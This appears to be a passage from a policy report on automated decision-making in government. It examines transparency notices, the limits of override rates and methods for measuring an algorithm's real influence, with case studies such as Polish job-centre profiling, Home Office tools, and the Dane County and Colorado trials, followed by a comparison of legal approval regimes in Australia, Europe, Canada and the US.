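The most detailed British research on these questions is a study BritainThinks carried out in April and May 2021 for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. BritainThinks recruited 36 people, of whom 32 completed all three phases. Participants answered questions on an online platform and met in 90-minute video groups of six. The researchers showed them examples from parking, recruitment and policing, then had them design their own transparency information.

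Participants most wanted to know what the algorithm's role would be, why the public body was using it and how to ask a question or find out more. For uses with high risk or impact, they wanted the body to tell them this directly, before or when they encountered the algorithm. Everything else, including the data sets, human oversight and technical details, could go on a website, which most expected to look at only if they had a problem or concern.

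This supports a short notice that states the automated system's role, with further details available elsewhere. But the researchers chose participants for variety, not to represent the population, and they warn against generalising from the numbers. None of the three examples involved a refused benefit. The researchers also recorded what people said they would read, which may differ from what they do when they receive a refusal. By the final phase, participants had spent weeks on a subject most had never thought about before.

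Similarly, people who complain to the Defender of Rights complain far more about the outcome than about the process. The ombudsman attributes this partly to their being unable to see the process. Low demand for information about algorithms is therefore weak evidence that people would not use it if it came with the refusal.

### Who carries the burden

Critics object that a notice shifts work from the agency that chose the system to the person with the least time and knowledge to check it. The Defender of Rights makes a similar point about French agencies that do comply, because the public still has to make sense of what they publish. It cites a 2023 survey in which only 24% of respondents said they knew exactly what AI means. The courts that asked claimants to prove the use of an undisclosed algorithm imposed an extreme version of this burden.

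Claimants can rely on an adviser to understand and use a notice. In about nine in ten of the French cases, one lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant. He had specialised in technology law before moving to social benefits, and he argued in tribunals across the country that the mention of automated processing was missing. One adviser who understands a notice can use it for hundreds of people. But relying on one lawyer also makes the system fragile, because without Desfarges French courts would hardly have heard the argument.

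A better reply is to make the agency do more, such as stating the automated system's role without waiting for a request, enclosing the summary that the officer read, and bearing the burden of proof if it leaves something out. IPC NSW's *Automated decision-making, digital government and preserving information access rights* (2024) reminds New South Wales agencies that they must help people who seek information and that their contracts must secure access to what suppliers hold. The Defender of Rights recommends a right to an explanation for all partly and fully automated decisions. It also suggests tools that let people change an input, such as their age, and see how that affects the result.

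These measures answer the objection for faults that show up in a single file, such as a missing letter, but they do much less about unfair selection. If a score flagged a woman because of her nationality, she could read an accurate notice carefully and still have no way of knowing this, because the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of cases.

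## When the stated role and the actual role differ

A public body can describe a system's role in a register entry or decision letter only as accurately as it understands that role. If a department believes that a tool only advises, but its officers adopt almost all of its recommendations without checking them, the department will disclose the wrong role in good faith.

The stated and actual roles can differ without anyone planning it. Suppose the benefits department shows a recommendation to "refuse" or "pay" on each file and gives officers eight minutes per claim. To agree, an officer clicks a button. To disagree, she has to read the file, find a reason and perhaps defend it to her manager. If she pays a claim against the advice and the claim turns out to be false, the mistake is hers, whereas an officer who followed bad advice has an excuse. She is free to reject the recommendation, but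 most of the job's pressures push her towards accepting it.

### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest figure for a department to produce is its override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the system's output. If officials handle 1,000 cases and follow the system in 950, the override rate is 5%. A critic will call that rubber-stamping, and the department will reply that its system is good and its officials recognise good advice.

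The rate is consistent with both accounts because it doesn't show what the officers would have decided without seeing the output. If they would have matched the output 930 times anyway, its net effect is 20 cases. If they would have matched it 600 times, the net effect is 350 cases, more than a third of the total.

Even these are net figures, because seeing a recommendation can move some officers towards it and others away from it. In the version with 930 matches, officers working alone disagree with the system in 70 cases, so seeing the output can have changed disagreement to agreement in at most 70. They disagree in 50 cases after seeing it, so it can have changed agreement to disagreement in at most 50. If each case has only two possible outcomes, the output changed between 20 and 120 decisions. In the version with 600 matches, it changed between 350 and 450.

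A high override rate doesn't show that a system has little influence. If officers reject 300 of 1,000 recommendations but would have disagreed with 600 had they decided the cases without seeing them, the system changed at least 300 decisions.

The override rate also does not show which recommendations officers reject. Suppose the system recommends refusal in 100 of the 1,000 cases. If all 50 overrides are among those 100, officers rejected half of the recommended refusals; if none are, officers accepted all of them. A department that publishes an override rate should at least break it down by what the system recommended.

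Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British guidance nevertheless tells organisations to regard decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Officers could avoid that classification by regularly rejecting some sound advice.

### Comparing decisions made with and without the output

One better method is blind comparison, in which a second officer decides the same file without seeing the output and the department compares the two decisions. Officers also disagree with each other, so the department needs to have two officers decide some files blind to learn how much disagreement is normal. It could also ask one officer to record a provisional decision before seeing the output. This takes less staff time and captures every change of mind, but it affects the decisions being measured,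 because an officer who has already written "pay" may stick to it. That effect may be beneficial, as Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they used an algorithm's advice.

The other method is randomised display. The system produces an output for every case, and the department shows it to officers in half of them, chosen at random. The net effect is the difference between the two halves in how often officers agree with the output, measured on real cases. With 500 cases in each half, a department would almost certainly detect the effect of 350 in 1,000. The effect of 20 in 1,000 would be hard to distinguish from random variation, and the department would need about 2,200 cases in each half to have a good chance of detecting it. Timing also matters, because officers who have used a tool for years may have learned to reach the same conclusions,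 so that hiding the output changes little.

Both methods suit systems that show their output to an official. A ranking or cut-off influences decisions earlier, by selecting which cases officials review. A department can test that influence by sending officials some cases chosen at random, as the DWP does with the control group for its Advances Model. To test an AI summary, the department would compare the decisions of officers who read the summary with those of officers who read the file.

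After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which the judge received the assessment in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the assessment (716 of 948) and 69.9% of cases without it (659 of 943).

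| Per 1,000 cases | Matches when officials see the output | Matches when they do not | Overrides | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who mostly agreed anyway | 950 | 930 | 50 | 20 |
| Officers who mostly deferred | 950 | 600 | 50 | 350 |
| The Dane County trial | 755 | 699 | 245 | 56 |

The judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, nearly five times the rate in the invented example. Yet the net effect was almost three times the example's smaller figure.

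The judge demanded cash bail at almost the same rate with the assessment (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%), but the assessment seems to have changed who had to pay. A court that monitored only its bail rate would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Measuring how often decisions agree with a system's output can also miss the system's influence. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide each weekday which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a 17-month trial there covering 4,681 children. For randomly selected households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal into foster care within two years. They did so in at least 73% of these cases. Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than those in the control group.

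The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, they could focus their discussions on what was new in the current report. Having the score changed which children the teams investigated, but counting only how often they followed it would have shown little influence. To learn a system's actual role, a public body therefore has to compare what happens to people with and without the system, as well as measure how often officials agree with it.

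### Profiling in Polish job centres

Hardly any public bodies run trials like these, so most field evidence consists of override counts, rules and staff manuals. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, an annual report on digital rights, a staff member interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile and the help they could apply for. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that the Ministry of Labour kept the scores secret. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third, which in practice reduced their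 chances of getting help.

The software's role was officially advisory, because officials could change a profile. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz found in 2015 that officials changed fewer than one profile in 100.

That figure alone has the same weakness as the 5% in the example, since officials might have chosen the same profiles without the software. But in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Staff who considered the tool useless but left its results unchanged probably did not do so because they agreed with them. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Since the profile also fixed which kinds of help a person could get, the software came close to a determining role.

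Officials did have influence before the software produced a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* finds that using the software took a great deal of discretion. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, and a counsellor could perhaps get a different profile by changing the answer. An override count would record this as agreement, so the low override rate overstates the software's control in some cases, though nobody can tell from the count how many.

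*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) draws on the Polish case to group the factors that shape officials' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Only the technology factors concern the software itself. Two job centres could therefore run identical software but give it different actual roles if one manager welcomed corrections and the other questioned them.

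### Visa applications and immigration enforcement in the United Kingdom

From 2015, the Home Office used a streaming tool to sort visa applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that challenged the tool in court, argued that the tool put applicants into three channels, including a fast lane that campaigners called "speedy boarding for white people". EIN, an immigration law news service, reported that the government refused to explain how the tool worked, citing an exemption for immigration matters. Personnel Today reported that the Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case.

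Officially, the tool allocated work and officers decided the applications. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who inspects the Home Office's immigration work, warned that it risked becoming a decision-making tool in practice. An officer who opens a file already marked as high risk may read an ordinary bank statement with suspicion. A higher refusal rate among high-risk files would not have proved that the rating influenced officers, because an accurate rating would also produce one. The Home Office could have tested for this influence by giving officers a sample of files with the rating removed.

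The Home Office still uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to run immigration enforcement. It applies fixed rules to people's records and recommends the next step, such as preparing to remove someone from the country or moving them to digital reporting. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that the final decision always rests with the caseworker, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Staff also have to enter an accepted action in another system before it takes effect. Elsewhere in the notice, the Home Office describes the tool as merely recommending which case a caseworker should prioritise. Recommending an action on a case and recommending which case to prioritise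 are different roles, and IPIC seems to have both.

The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the department could black out parts of some documents, and it relied on user guides and what the department told it. A guide can show that caseworkers are allowed to reject a recommendation, but records of their work are needed to show how often they do so and whether they read the file first.

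Judging by the staff manuals, accepting a recommendation seems easier than rejecting one. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group that obtained the manuals, reports that caseworkers must give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. After a rejection, they must also update other systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. Under several sets of rules, they have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance. For some uses, the manuals contain no guidance on how to review a recommendation.

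The Home Office sensibly collects explanations of rejections because they help it find faults in the rules and data. The shorter period for reversing acceptances may reflect the need to get on with an accepted action. But together these arrangements favour enforcement, since the easier choice moves a person towards removal. They also bias what the department learns, because it learns about the bad recommendations that caseworkers noticed but not the ones they let through.

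When an official accepts a recommendation without recording a reason, a court or an auditor has little to examine. Lawyers for people in immigration detention, quoted by Privacy International, say that this sometimes happens. The officials may still have thought about the recommendations, but the department could not easily prove it.

The Home Office could produce some of the missing evidence with little effort. Managers can already generate reports on all activity in the tool for periods of up to six months, so counting rejections would take minutes. Asking for a one-line reason for a random sample of acceptances would take a little more work. To measure how much the recommendations influence decisions, the department would also need caseworkers to decide a sample of cases without seeing the tool's recommendation.

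It can even be unclear whether a tool is in use. A related Home Office tool recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing an electronic ankle tag. The department told Privacy International that it had stopped using this tool in August 2023, but a letter it sent to a law firm in May 2024 referred to a recommendation from an automated support tool. The letter may have used an old template, or the department may still have been using the tool.

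### When officials follow bad advice and when they resist it

Psychologists describe two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine, either by following wrong advice or by overlooking a problem because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. These errors can offset each other, so *Man and Machine* and similar reviews can report weak average effects even when officials err in both directions.

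Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) looked for a third pattern, selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits their stereotypes. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed no such pattern.

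The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made them alert to discrimination. If so, the result may reflect a period when officials were unusually careful. For departments, selective adherence would be worse than uniform deference in one respect, because officials could override 10% of recommendations overall but hardly any of those against a particular minority.

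Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments in which people predicted risk with the help of an algorithm. In Green's summary, the advice made predictions more accurate, but people were bad at judging when it was wrong and usually departed from it in the wrong cases. They also responded to it in racially biased ways, and explanations of the algorithm did not help. In a later study, seeing a risk score led people to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. This matters for law because an official may have to balance risk against hardship or fairness, and the score could affect how she weighs them even if she rejects the advice it implies.

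Evidence from work with real cases is more mixed. Green cites a study in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often reject algorithms' recommendations to release people. Their independence made outcomes worse, as several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

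Call screeners at a child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a period when a fault made the agency's tool display some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They were not told which scores were faulty, so they must have used other information about the case.

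The Dane County trial falls in between. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions or make them worse, measured by whether people given a signature bond went on to miss court or offend. Following the recommendation alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, with or without the assessment, mostly because it called for cash bail for people who would not have missed court or offended. The trial's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), found hints that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men it rated as risky. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it cannot show how judges in general respond.

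*Man and Machine* (2026) reviews this research for criminal courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to advice. An aid can have a modest effect on average and still be decisive for some defendants, as the unchanged bail rate in Dane County illustrates.

These findings probably conflict in part because the people studied differed in how much they knew that the system did not. Participants in online experiments typically have little information beyond the data on the screen. Colorado's social workers had just heard the new allegation, which the model did not use, and they knew what went into the score. They also discussed each case as a group. Other studies, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, link over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure,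 and find less of it among people who must account for their decisions. On this evidence, a benefits officer with eight minutes, a one-page summary and no duty to explain why they accepted the system's output is poorly placed to catch errors.

### Green's argument about human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee public bodies' algorithms. He concludes that such policies do harm as well as failing to help. His argument has four premises:

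1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the understanding that a person will oversee the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The harms that worried lawmakers therefore remain.
4. The promise of oversight reassures the public, and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

If all four hold, requiring human oversight legitimises flawed tools.

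Green's survey supports the claim that governments rely on human oversight. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, others emphasize officials' discretion, and the most demanding require human input to be "meaningful", a term whose legal meaning varies by country. None required an agency to test, before launch, whether its staff could oversee the tool. Oversight is rarely the only condition, however. Green acknowledges that several of these policies also require impact assessments that check the algorithm's accuracy and fairness.

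Green's case depends mostly on the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. He supports it with experiments and an argument about the task itself. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction unaided. He also argues that the usual remedies are inadequate, because officials allowed to override algorithms tend to do so badly, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

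The best reply is that this claim is too general. Staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, and staff in Colorado made better use of a score than any of the rules for following it that Grimon and Mills simulated. The Colorado results came out after Green's article, which did mention Allegheny County as an exception. Green's argument about the task also assumes that the official and the algorithm are doing the same job with the same information. An officer who knows about the landlord's letter does not need to outperform the model statistically to see that its advice is wrong.

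These successes come from places where staff had extra information and, in Colorado, time for a group discussion, so they don't show that oversight works in general. An agency that cannot show that it has similar conditions has no good reason to expect similar results.

Whether the harms remain depends on what the judge's decisions are compared with. The Dane County judge made fewer mistakes with the assessment than if the court had simply followed its recommendation, so the judge corrected some of the tool's errors. But the judge did about as well without the assessment. A defender of oversight can say that the judge protected defendants from the tool, but Green can ask why the court needed it. He adds that even a skilled reviewer cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. Better review might make such a system harder to oppose.

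Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court praised such scores for improving decisions, but upheld Mr Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. The court could answer that a score can be one factor among several without changing the outcome of every case. Even so, the court made a finding about what the judge would have decided without seeing the score, which nobody had observed.

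Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The Austrian employment service, the AMS, praised its algorithm's precision but, when challenged, called it only a "second opinion".

These examples show that officials use human oversight as a defence, but showing that oversight rules reduce scrutiny overall would require comparing places with and without such rules. Some cases count against that claim. Poland abolished its profiling and the Home Office withdrew its visa tool, although officials formally made the final decisions in both. Other cases support Green. An Austrian court lifted the ban on the AMS system partly because caseworkers made the final decision, and the British regulator accepted a similar assurance about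 IPIC. Both the court and the regulator accepted these assurances before anyone had measured what staff did with the output.

Green's critics can also say that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. The law often gives the power to decide to a person, and a claimant may want someone to hear what is unusual about her case even if the model is more accurate on average. That is a good reason to keep people in these decisions. But it doesn't justify a review where the official doesn't read the file, because that official isn't hearing the claimant or using the power to decide.

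Green would keep people involved, but he would make the agency prove, before it adopts a tool, that its own staff can oversee the tool and make better decisions with it than without it. For a benefits department, that would mean running the blind comparison or the randomised display as a pilot, while it could still abandon the tool.

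## Who approves a role, and on what evidence

Approval rarely depends on the kind of trial that Green proposes. A parliament may let computers make any decision under a statute without having seen any software, and a department may approve a system based on a questionnaire that is mostly about the system's data and effects. One American proposal would subject some software to the public consultation that federal agencies must hold before making binding rules.

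### Australian statutes that let computers decide

Australian Acts often authorise automation in a single broad sentence. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the departmental secretary use computer programs for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law, and treats each result as the secretary's own decision. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number of such provisions at 46 as of 2024 and object that many came with no safeguards. Section 6A approves a determining role for automated systems in all these decisions, from working out a pension rate to cutting off a payment, without approving any particular system.

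The bill on "evaluative determinations" mentioned earlier is now law. It amends the Act that governs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), and its rules on automation took effect eight days later. An evaluative determination means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and her co-authors know of no earlier Australian statute that expressly let computers exercise discretion.

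Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes what has to happen before a program can make such a determination:

1. Parliament or the minister designates a provision of the Act. Parliament designated four, which cover the grouping of supports in older plans and the payment of claims. The minister can add more by an instrument that Parliament may strike down.
2. The chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) arranges in writing for a program to act under that provision, and cannot delegate this task.
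3. The chief executive makes a "standard operating procedure instrument". It lists circumstances in which the determination must always go a certain way, and they must be objective enough for a program to detect.
4. The program handles cases that fit the list, and a person handles the rest.

The House of Representatives added a duty to publish the proposed instrument seven days in advance. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says this gives people time to understand the process. The department's summary of the Senate's later changes, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no amendments on automation.

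One example in the explanatory memorandum is a claim for low-cost assistive technology, which the program could approve if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on a list and fits the person's plan. Late claims are harder to automate. Since 1 December 2026, participants have had 90 days to claim for a support, and a program can easily count days. But the chief executive may accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances, and a date field won't show that the participant spent three months in hospital. An instrument would remove this discretion if it rejected every late claim instead of sending them to staff. Parliament cannot strike down the instrument, although it can strike down the minister's additions to the list of provisions.

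It is also not entirely clear whether a predictive model's score is an "objective" circumstance. Suppose the NDIA scored claims for risk, as the benefits department does in the earlier example. A program can establish with certainty that a claim scored 70, which might make the score seem objective, but the chief executive would also have to be satisfied that refusal was always right at that score. That would be hard to maintain if many claims scoring 70 were correct.

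People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026) reports the government's assurance that matters requiring judgement must go to a person. This is accurate only for the judgement that remains after an instrument has turned the standard cases into rules. In the assistive technology example, the explanatory memorandum describes the judgement as "standardised into objective rules".

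Brennan and colleagues generally oppose automating discretionary decisions unless it clearly benefits the person affected. They also object that the minister could in theory designate every provision in the Act, since the only test for evaluative determinations is whether the minister is satisfied that automation is "appropriate". The government answers that Parliament listed only provisions for which the whole process was already clear, and that the others need more design work. Brennan and her co-authors see this as a reason for Parliament to wait and decide for itself.

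The practical case for automation is strongest for payments, because the NDIA processes over 660,000 claims a day. Computers already supported a significant number of these before the approval. The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps", such as testing, legal advice and audits, to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do. The minister can make particular steps compulsory, but otherwise the chief executive largely chooses the evidence.

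### Tools that only recommend

The NDIA generally does not need statutory authority to use a program that assists an official, for instance by recommending an outcome. But the Act defines administrative action so broadly that a formal arrangement may also cover recommendations. The NDIA could therefore use the same advisory tool with or without an arrangement, and would have to publish a statement naming the provisions involved only if it had one.

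This could matter a great deal for planning, where the NDIA sets how much support a person gets. The agency intends to base assessments on a tool, I-CAN version 6. Brennan and her co-authors, drawing on press reports, write that staff will no longer be able to amend the plan it generates and can only request a new assessment with different inputs. An NDIA spokesperson said the tool was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the assessments.

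The government has not yet designated the new planning provisions, and People with Disability Australia reports that much of the detail is undecided. If staff pass on whatever budget the tool produces, the NDIA could describe this as assistance and avoid seeking approval for one of the scheme's most important decisions.

The aged-care tool described earlier raises the same difficulty. Davy explains in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that assessors may override its result only in a few predefined circumstances. The health department stresses that the tool uses fixed rules and is not AI, but this does not address the assessors' complaint, which is about the tool's role.

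### Limits in Germany, Italy and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official deciding whether a person is suitable for a licence, for example, may use software but may not leave the decision to it. Separate provisions on taxes and social benefits, however, allow fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they do not repeat the ban on automating discretion.

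Under Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025, public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. This prevents AI from determining administrative decisions without anyone having to examine a particular system. The article would not stop a program of fixed rules from deciding alone if the program falls outside the definition of AI. It also does not specify what the responsible person must do, so an official who signs every AI proposal unread would comply, at least on paper.

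Finland has regulated automated decisions since May 2023. An authority may automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, which excludes a model that derives its own rules from past cases. Before using the system, the authority must also adopt a formal deployment decision and publish it online.

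The Finnish deployment decision comes closer to approving a role than the German or Italian rules do, because it concerns a particular automated process and someone has to take responsibility for it. But the authority approves its own process, and it needs no deployment decision for a tool that only advises. Germany and Italy leave the same gap for advisory tools. All three countries regulate a tool's move from advising to deciding, but a tool can formally remain advisory even if officials accept nearly all its recommendations.

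### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments start with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which applies to advisory tools as well as to systems that decide alone. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system it has built.

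The department needs to know how the system will assist or replace an official's judgement, but most of the risk points are for other topics. Of a possible 169 points, 55 are for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for a single question about the decision itself. The 20 questions on impact cover matters such as rights, health and whether the effects are reversible.

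The score as a percentage of 169 gives the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, level II from 26 to 50%, level III from 51 to 75%, and level IV covers everything above that. The 2023 text of the directive attached these duties to the levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
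| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

A department could replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Under the changes announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments must publish the assessment and the review's findings before launch. Outsiders can therefore see some of the evidence while the department can still change its plans. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, further amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring.

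Suppose the benefits department's model gets 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score. The model's score then falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and it drops to level II. The model's role in each decision is unchanged, but under the 2023 text the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its most senior official to approve the system. Audit trails and good appeal procedures reduce harm, so some credit for them is reasonable, but it is less clear why they should remove the need for a human decision.

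The score is also fairly insensitive to role, because each level spans about 42 points. If the department let an advisory model with a score of 60 refuse claims automatically, and this added 15 points, the total would be 75, or 44%, and the model would stay at level II.

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about mitigation, this rule is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On questions about risk, the rule is lenient, and a department that knows little about a supplier's model could end up with lighter duties than one that investigated.

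Tools that prioritise cases can score particularly low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that manages the workload on benefit claims give it 30 points, which put it at level I, where it needed no expert review. According to the published answers, officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. That is a useful safeguard for clients who know to ask, but at level I the department does not have to tell them about the tool.

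Under Canada's procedure, approval covers both a system and a description of its role, and from level III the procedure also rules out full automation. The evidence is mainly the department's own answers to a questionnaire and, from level II, an expert's review. Neither the questionnaire nor the requirement that a human make the final decision measures how often officials would have decided differently without the system's output.

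### Testing and waivers in the United States

US federal agencies have one set of minimum practices for all high-impact AI. Under M-25-21, the White House memorandum discussed earlier, an agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, and the tests must reflect the results expected in real use. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model can test it by submitting queries and studying the answers. Agencies must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and effects on people. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk.

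The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency reports waivers to the White House budget office and publishes summaries with the reasons. Pilots of limited scale and duration can also be exempt if the officer certifies and tracks them.

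Approvals and waivers apply to a particular use, so they are closer to decisions about a role than Canada's points are. An agency that had tested a model for sorting mail could not simply cite that test to justify using the model to assess disability claims. The weakness is that the agency that wants the tool also grants the waiver. The phrase "unacceptable impediment" can also be read broadly, so an agency with a large backlog could argue that testing a triage tool would delay the work the tool is meant to speed up.

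The memorandum requires testing, and so did Canada's 2023 text, though chiefly for bias. The memorandum also requires agencies to train the people who oversee a system, but it does not specifically require the comparison Green proposes between officials' decisions with and without the system.

### Software as an unannounced rule

The Social Security Administration requires disability examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide a claim. The tool takes them screen by screen through the five steps set by regulation, with required fields. It then turns their answers into a standard explanation, which becomes the agency's official reasons and part of the record that judges read on appeal.

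Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that software like this can work as a binding rule the agency never announced. US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, and courts consider whether an agency's action is binding in practice. If the software's screens make a lawful line of reasoning hard to enter, examiners will tend not to use it. It then won't appear in the explanation, so a court has no reason to ask why it is missing.

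Talbert, a data scientist, gives an example from version 9.0 of eCAT. The agency configured the software so that examiners could not inadvertently use medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a determination, but it did not change the regulation. The word "inadvertently" weakens the example because it suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake. If the regulations already ruled out that use of the rule, the software merely enforced them. Talbert also does not say how many claims the change affected.

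Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk assessment tool for detention decisions so that the tool could no longer recommend release. One study that Talbert cites estimated that this cut releases by half. The tool made recommendations both before and after the change, so an approval for an advisory role would have covered both versions, despite the important change in what the tool could recommend.

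An agency could point out that federal law exempts rules of organisation and procedure from public consultation, and could argue that eCAT just organises the examiner's work. It could also point out that agencies may develop policy case by case. Talbert replies that a constraint in software applies before an examiner opens any case, and that the examiner cannot adjust it to fit the facts. This reply is persuasive for fields that block a lawful argument, but much less so for fields that only put the arguments in order.

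Consultation also takes time, and agencies update software constantly. To keep the duty manageable, Talbert would apply it only when three conditions are met: officials must use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; its design limits legally permissible reasoning across cases; and that design shapes the official record. Agencies would have to disclose the relevant features and consider whether major changes need public comment, but they would not have to publish source code.

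The third condition excludes a lot. The benefits department in the earlier example changed its policy when it lowered its cut-off, but the cut-off might never appear in the reasons for a refusal. Officials give no reasons for claims that a ranking leaves unopened. Talbert's test fits tools that guide an official's reasoning better than tools that select cases.

Rulemaking would approve the rule inside the software, rather than a system or a role. The other procedures can easily overlook that rule. The NDIS instruments do something similar, because they must set out which circumstances lead to which result. But they are published seven days in advance to help people understand the rule, and the explanatory memorandum mentions no duty to consider comments.

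### When the authority is missing

In *Pintarich*, the tax office could disown a computer-generated letter because no official had made a decision. The NDIS Act treats whatever a program does under an arrangement as the chief executive's own action, so the NDIA could not later claim that it had never made a decision.

The chief executive may replace an automated action that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the replacement to the day the program acted. A participant who had relied on an automated approval might lose it, although she could seek any review available for that kind of decision. Brennan and her co-authors point out that the chief executive cannot delegate this power, so staff who notice an error cannot correct it themselves under this provision. If a program sent out a letter that no arrangement covered, the question in *Pintarich* would arise again.

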